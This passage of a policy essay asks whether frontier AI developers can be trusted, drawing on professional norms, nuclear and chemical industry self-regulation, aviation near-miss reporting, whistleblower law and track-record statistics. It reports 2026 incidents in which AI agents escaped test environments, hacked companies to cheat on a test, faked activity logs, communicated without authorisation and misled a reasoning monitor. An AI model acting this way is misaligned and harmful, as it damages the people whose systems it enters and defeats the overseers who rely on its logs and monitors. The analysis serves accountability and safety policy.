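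Under the FDA's rule, an agency that agreed with them would have withheld approval until Anthropic produced better evidence. Applied strictly, the rule would block almost every frontier model today, because no developer can yet supply such proof. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence for some uses than for others. For example, it might allow a model to draft letters but not to run unsupervised inside the company building its successor.

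## Can professional norms hold AI companies to their word?

The FDA decides which drugs doctors may prescribe, but it does not supervise how they prescribe them. Patients rely on the medical profession to do that. The profession trains doctors, sets their duties and can end their careers. AI companies have no regulator like the FDA, so it matters whether their employees would refuse to go along with a broken promise.

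Companies can drop their promises about AI without breaking any law. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). After about 4,000 of its employees protested against a military contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in 2025.

### How a profession produces trust

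In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the American sociologist Paul Starr describes a profession as an occupation that governs itself through required training and discipline by colleagues, has a base of specialised knowledge, and puts service before profit. These features give a stranger several reasons to trust a member:

- *Controlled entry* keeps out people without the skill. A patient who has never met her surgeon knows that he passed examinations most people would fail.
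- *Shared knowledge* lets colleagues recognise bad work that a patient would miss.
- *Duties to third parties* limit what a client or employer can ask for. An auditor owes shareholders an honest opinion, even though managers would prefer a kind one.
- *Expulsion* gives members something to lose. A doctor whose hospital tells her to falsify a record may lose one job by refusing, but she could lose every future job by agreeing.

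American doctors did not always have this standing. In the 1830s and 1840s many states repealed their medical licensing laws, and patients chose freely among physicians, homeopaths and herbalists. States began to bring licensing back in the 1870s. The American Medical Association grew from about 8,000 members in 1900 to about 70,000 in 1910. It also began grading medical schools, and the number of schools fell from 162 in 1906 to 95 in 1915. By then medicine had also become better at curing people.

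Starr argues that doctors gained authority because patients both accepted their judgement and came to depend on them. Patients needed a doctor's signature to get certain drugs, a hospital bed or an insurance payment. Some apparent trust in doctors was therefore closer to default trust.

### Do professions protect the public or themselves?

Closing medical schools also made doctors scarcer and better paid. Only two of the seven medical schools for black students survived. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that medical licensing mainly restricted competition, and the sociologist Magali Larson described professions in 1977 as projects to control a market.

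Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) argues that occupations compete for the right to handle particular problems. In the United States, for example, psychiatrists took over from the clergy much of the work of advising people on personal troubles. Similarly, non-profit researchers, consulting companies and accountants now all present themselves as the right people to assess AI models.

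In *Doctoring Together* (1975), a study of a large medical practice, the American sociologist Eliot Freidson found that doctors who thought a colleague incompetent mostly spoke to him privately or stopped sending him patients. That protected their own patients but left others in his care. Around 2010, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, state medical boards took serious action against roughly three in a thousand American doctors each year. The rate could be low because training keeps out bad doctors or because colleagues don't report them.

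Freidson still defended professions in *Professionalism* (2001) because he thought managers and markets would make worse decisions about skilled work. A profession's monopoly can be self-serving and also protect patients, as long as the profession expels members who harm them.

### Are AI developers' staff a profession?

| Mark of a profession | American doctors | Staff of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
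| Controlled entry | A degree, examinations and a state licence | None, since companies hire whom they like |
| Shared knowledge | Agreed treatments for many conditions | Common basic techniques, but secret new ones and no agreed way to make a model safe |
| Duties to third parties | Duties to patients and public health that courts and boards enforce | Voluntary codes of ethics |
| Expulsion | A state board can take away the licence | None, since someone dismissed for recklessness can join a rival |

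AI researchers most resemble a profession in their shared knowledge, but that knowledge is limited on safety. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A court would therefore struggle to judge an alignment researcher by what a competent peer would have done, as it can with a surgeon.

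The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics under which members should avoid harm and report risks. The association can expel members who break the code, but people don't need to be members to work at OpenAI.

An attempt to license software engineers failed for a similar reason. Texas began issuing licences in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013. Few employers asked for a licence and the law rarely required one, so only 81 people took the examination before the examiners dropped it in 2019.

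Evaluators may become a profession before developers do. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification gives evaluators a reason not to approve a bad model, provided the state is willing to revoke their certificates.

Licensing AI developers' staff would not be enough to make them resist their employers. Arthur Andersen's partners were licensed accountants, and they still approved Enron's accounts. A profession protects a member who refuses an order only if she can find work elsewhere, and an AI researcher has few frontier developers to choose from.

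### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Companies can also police themselves as a group. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had faced the same fault in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on. Nine months after the accident, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

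The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years, and then grades the plant. It shows chief executives each other's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's own insurer charges less for plants with good grades. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the result as a surprising success. His title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

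INPO also had a regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that the managers' plans for improvement were inadequate. The board listened, and the chairman and president left in 1988.

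Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews, many of them presumably with people who had reason to praise INPO. But the plants' record also improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. However, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accuses the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed acid eating a hole in the lid of Davis-Besse's reactor before workers found the damage in 2002.

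INPO keeps its grades for nuclear plants secret. A campaign group sued to see its reports and lost in 1992. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it leaves the public to rely on the NRC. INPO may therefore have made the industry more trustworthy without giving outsiders much evidence of it.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopt such codes only in industries that people see as unsafe,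 untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Responsible Care required each company to reduce its waste but did not specify by how much. A company could have met this rule by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the study used these reports for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. It worked in three steps:

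1. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each type of factory and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release.
3. They scored each plant by how far it departed from that estimate, and averaged the scores for each firm.

About 130 of the firms were members in 1990. They were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier for their size and type of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by 0.045 points a year on a scale where a typical yearly change was about 0.4. After 1990, non-members' yearly cut in toxic emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2.

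The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak, as King and Lenox acknowledge. The difference in scores was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to firms that stayed out. The study better supports the conclusion that Responsible Care did not make members improve faster.

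Later research, published in 2013 by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxic air pollution than comparable plants but had far fewer accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own property and makes the news, whereas few people notice ordinary pollution. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary code most closely where breaking it would hurt them.

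### Why one scheme worked better

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Engineers from INPO and other companies | Each company assesses itself | The company's staff and an auditor it chooses |
| Penalty for poor performance | A bad grade before rival chief executives, dearer insurance, and sometimes a report to the regulator | Offers of help, and no expulsions | None |
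| Regulator in the background | The NRC can close a plant | The environmental regulator could enforce pollution law but not the code | No American agency can block a model |
| Competition between members | Little, since most companies served their own region | Strong | Fierce |

One board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and one of those cases ended in a closure.

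King and Lenox also point out that the chemical companies shared a reputation and set out to protect it. A fishing village will run out of fish if its rules against overfishing fail, but an industry can improve a bad reputation either by changing its behaviour or by changing only what people believe. A code that all members sign may even help the worst of them hide.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes use pressure groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. By 2002, the chemical industry had introduced a compulsory security programme with such outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

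Frontier AI has two of INPO's advantages, since there are few companies and an accident at one would damage them all. But nuclear operators seldom competed for customers, so they could share their mistakes freely, while AI developers that did so would be helping their rivals. Antitrust law also limits agreements between competitors. Lau and colleagues report that four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown. An AI version of INPO would probably need a law that allowed it to penalise members.

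### What AI staff did in 2026

Without a profession or an industry inspector, AI developers' own staff are best placed to hold them to their word. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). A week later 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)).

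Signing the letter carried little risk. Amodei signed too, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement of support. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think a slowdown may be needed, but it did not commit any of them to stop work.

Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took a greater risk by signing an open letter that urged their companies to resist the US military's demands for looser limits on AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI still made its own agreement with the defence department.

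Staff can force a company to act if nearly all of them threaten to leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and his departure put that sale at risk.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Within a week, Amodei called for a slowdown and promised to admit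 embedded evaluators.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. He said AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly objected that OpenAI fixes problems after releasing products, which guarantees regular failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). The reply does not answer his argument, because he objected to learning from failures as a method.

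### What can outsiders infer from a resignation?

Large companies always have some unhappy employees, so a single resignation with a public warning is weak evidence that a company is careless. In a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, each employee has a 0.1 per cent chance of resigning this way in a given year if the company is careful, and a 0.3 per cent chance if it is careless. At least one such resignation would happen in 86 per cent of years if the company is careful and in almost every year if it is careless. Five or more would happen in about 5 per cent of years if it is careful and 72 per cent if it is careless, so seeing that many in a year would multiply the odds of carelessness by about 14.

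Real resignations are not independent, so a cluster of them is weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team to join METR when Coxon resigned, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

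What a departing employee says, and how they know it, matters more than the number of resignations. Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared 12 launches. Coxon worked on training, but Hubinger, who works on alignment, confirmed Coxon's most important claim about Anthropic. That Hubinger could say this and keep his job also counts in Anthropic's favour, though the company itself often warns of catastrophe. Its tolerance for dissent would be better tested if an employee publicly disputed one of its risk ratings.

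Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has told researchers who put safety first to quit the frontier companies. In an essay of 8 October, Bengio (2026) argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that hopes to recruit such researchers.

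The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation, which then loses its most useful critics. If everyone like Hubinger left Anthropic, its remaining staff would be less likely to object to a reckless release, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it. Bengio's advice works best if those who leave take jobs where they can still influence the companies, as Benton did.

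### When silence is no reassurance

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this case and a more ambiguous one. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can hardly tell who is right.

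Even without such agreements, staff have a financial reason to keep quiet, because bad news could reduce the value of their company's shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public, and Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that many of their employees will soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more.

If ten employees know of a serious fault and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, all ten will stay silent 90 per cent of the time. If each has a 20 per cent chance, they will all stay silent only 11 per cent of the time. The absence of complaints is reassuring only in the second case, so outsiders need to know how free the staff are to speak.

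### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Most American whistleblower laws protect private employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but few rules exist for AI developers to breach. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which also requires incident reports, has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers of a catastrophic danger. It makes the largest developers run an anonymous reporting channel.

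SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon might not have qualified. The danger they report must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the July hacking, the danger would probably have fallen short of that threshold. The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

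Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and members of both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it breaks no law. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

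As of June 2026, there had been no action on the bill since its referral to a committee (LegisLetter's *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 30 November the House postponed a separate bill on whistleblowing by contractors (Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026)). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

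Employees may gain some protection sooner if their companies go public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If Anthropic were listed, an employee could be paid for exposing a false safety claim made to investors. She would have no such protection or reward for reporting a danger that the company had described honestly in its prospectus and then ignored.

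## What can a track record prove?

Outsiders who cannot count on employees to speak up can still look at a company's record. Zucker calls trust based on such a record process-based. It is the kind of trust a town gives a shopkeeper after years of honest dealing. By the end of 2026 the frontier developers had released dozens of models, and none had caused a catastrophe.

In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a good record on the auction site eBay. An established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards, some from his own well-reviewed account and some from new accounts he had opened for the experiment. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more to the established account. They had good reason to, because the dealer had made many sales, the same man ran the account each time, and a buyer who received a torn postcard could see the tear and complain publicly.

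A reputation for AI safety lacks most of these supports. People who use ChatGPT or Claude every day, mostly for things like recipes and letters, can judge the answers they get but can't see what a model does in its developer's own tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's public record showed no case of a Claude model breaking into a stranger's computer systems. This had happened in January and April, but Anthropic did not know. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the April case only when it searched its records in July. It found the January case a few weeks later.

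A company can also change owners, and its good conduct under one set is weaker evidence of how it will behave under the next. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, turned its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, and by autumn 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Forty releases without a catastrophe

If every release independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a clean record over *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

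| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest rate the record leaves open | Time needed at 40 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 7% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 7½ years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 750 years |

Forty clean releases rule out only failure rates above roughly 7 per cent per release. The true rate may be one in a million, but anyone who believes that needs a reason other than the record. The industry would need about 3,000 clean releases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

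A track record can also be measured in conversations, and people have held billions of them with these models. If 100 billion conversations passed without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 in 100 billion, which still allows up to three catastrophes in the next 100 billion. Most conversations are also irrelevant to the danger, which depends on how a model responds to the few people who could build a biological weapon with its help. There may have been hardly any trials of that kind.

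Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that their work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing whether a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to about 342 years.

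Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if people start with no view about a program's failure rate and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident of a much longer run, they must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, experience with similar programs, or several versions written by separate teams. They concluded that none of it could justify confidence that a program meets the most extreme reliability requirements.

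AI is a harder case because each model differs from the last. A clean record may show only that earlier models were too weak to do much damage. In October, METR thought Anthropic's risk was low mainly for this reason. Even models from the same company and the same year can behave very differently. Anthropic rebuilt one of its break-ins as a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

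Good behaviour on one occasion can also be luck. In one of the real break-ins, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as a real company. In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding better. But when its researchers later reran the model from points in the same attack, it continued in most runs.

### Counting smaller failures

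Smaller failures are common enough to count. If a developer has three safeguards, and each fails in one release out of ten independently of the others, all three fail together once in 1,000 releases, which is too rare for anyone to confirm directly. But at least one safeguard would fail in about 27 per cent of releases, or about eleven out of forty, enough for a rough estimate of how reliable each safeguard is.

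The estimate goes wrong if one cause can defeat several safeguards. Anthropic found in testing that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Because the same error would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor, multiplying their failure rates would have made the combination look much safer than it was.

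### Kept and broken promises

A record is more useful for showing whether a company keeps its promises, since companies make many of them and some come with dates. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

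OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67 per cent, the average was 53, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did badly on protecting their models' weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

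These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Elsewhere the scoring is generous. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-made images and audio. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent therefore doesn't show that it kept 83 per cent of its promises. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments themselves, which were vague and included no way to check compliance.

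Later trackers have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies in July 2025. The best grades were a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C− for Google DeepMind. The panel judged how good the companies' practices were, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

Promises with dates are easier to judge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which it denied.

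Even a precise promise is hard to check if only the company can see whether it was kept. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share, but no outsider could have measured how much it received.

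A company can also keep a clean record by weakening its promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some threats from insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

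Some revisions are sensible, because a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes. Outsiders can judge revisions by their direction and timing. A company that is learning from experience should tighten some rules and loosen others, at times that have little to do with its product launches. If it loosens a rule just before the rule would have delayed a release, its remaining rules deserve less confidence.

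California's SB 53 makes such changes easier to follow. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days of the change. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's own framework. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 can hold a company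 to its framework, but the company writes the framework and can make it ambiguous.

### The break-ins of 2026

A record can also show whether a company reports its own failures. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own, and that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face for the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. Meta disclosed a similar breach within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported.

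Outside organisations also brought incidents to light. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. In September, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their accounts of what had gone wrong. OpenAI's later account is in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's later accounts are in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and in the assessment of the incidents that it published in September.

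| Date | Company | What it said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | The models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test that it ran without the usual safeguards |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the test machines online |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Four kinds of misaligned behaviour, including cheating, which training had reinforced, and unauthorised communication between agents |
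| 31 August | Anthropic | Poor operational security and two alignment problems |
| 9 September | Anthropic | The models reasoned with a bias towards carrying on, and were reckless |

In both cases the first account was more favorable to the company than the last. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September the company thought Claude had discounted considerable evidence to the contrary, and it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. OpenAI's August account added that one of its teams had noticed some of the suspicious activity in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July had not understood its significance.

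Both companies published quickly and warned that their findings were preliminary, so the errors may not have come from a desire to look good. Two cases also prove little. Still, a minister who reads a developer's first explanation of an accident should expect a later one to be less favorable to the developer.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but according to Mission Local, they examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about the models but provides little evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, on which trust in the company depends.

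### Should an admission raise trust or lower it?

When a company admits to an incident, that is evidence that it is careless, because something went wrong, and that it is honest, because it said so. The table gives an example in which outsiders begin by thinking a company equally likely to be careful or careless, and equally likely to be honest or dishonest. In a year, a careful company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident and a careless one a 50 per cent chance. An honest company discloses 90 per cent of its incidents, and a dishonest one 20 per cent.

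| | Chance that the company is careful | Chance that it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After it discloses an incident | 17% | 82% |
| After a year in which it discloses nothing | 57% | 44% |

So an admission should make people trust the company's reports more and its carefulness less. The public needs the company to be both careful and honest, but if it is careless, its honesty at least gives a regulator something to act on.

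The result changes if nearly every company has such incidents. By September Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all confirmed at least one. If a careful company's chance of an incident were 40 per cent instead of 10, the chance that a company that disclosed one was careful would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent, and the gain in apparent honesty would stay the same.

As with Anthropic's admission about its contractor filters, it also matters whether the secret would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was investigating when OpenAI came forward, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI also gave few details at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at AI companies were demanding more information, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Anthropic could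 more easily have stayed silent, because neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's, but poor evidence of care, because Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

A developer that has never searched its test records can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. Even a developer that does search can miss cases, as Anthropic did in its first search. A report of no incidents means little unless it also includes how many tests the developer checked and how.

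### How aviation learns from near misses

Airlines have dealt with the same reluctance to admit mistakes for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew mistook permission to approach the airport for permission to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

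The Federal Aviation Administration responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of its rules if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

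Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates the cause itself and publishes its findings with the airline's name. Aviation rules therefore protect people who admit small errors without letting a company give the only account of a disaster.

Reports help only if someone with power acts on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American pilot used the reporting system to call the aircraft's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the aircraft stayed in service until after the second crash.

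AI developers could copy much of this, but anonymity would protect them less. An anonymous pilot is one of tens of thousands, whereas an anonymous report about a model of a certain power might narrow the source to five companies. Developers also compete on their reputations for safety, so a company has a stronger motive than a pilot to hide a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

### What AI companies must report

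Under SB 53, developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and the result is death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
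- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had concluded more cautiously in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They found the same definition in newer laws in New York and Illinois. The case for a duty became stronger on 26 August, when METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. Establishing a duty would still require showing that the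 incident revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can know whether an incident reveals such a risk before seeing the details, which reports exist to supply. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report accepts that California will have to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

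On 18 November the state proposed to widen the duty to report incidents. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments, and recommends broader incident reporting and independent testing. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but now also wants SB 53 toughened. In Europe, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission, though it remains unsettled how far the EU's rules apply to a company's own tests.

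Wider reporting would not by itself give the public a record of each company. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the information. A citizen could learn from it how often AI developers have serious accidents, but not which ones.
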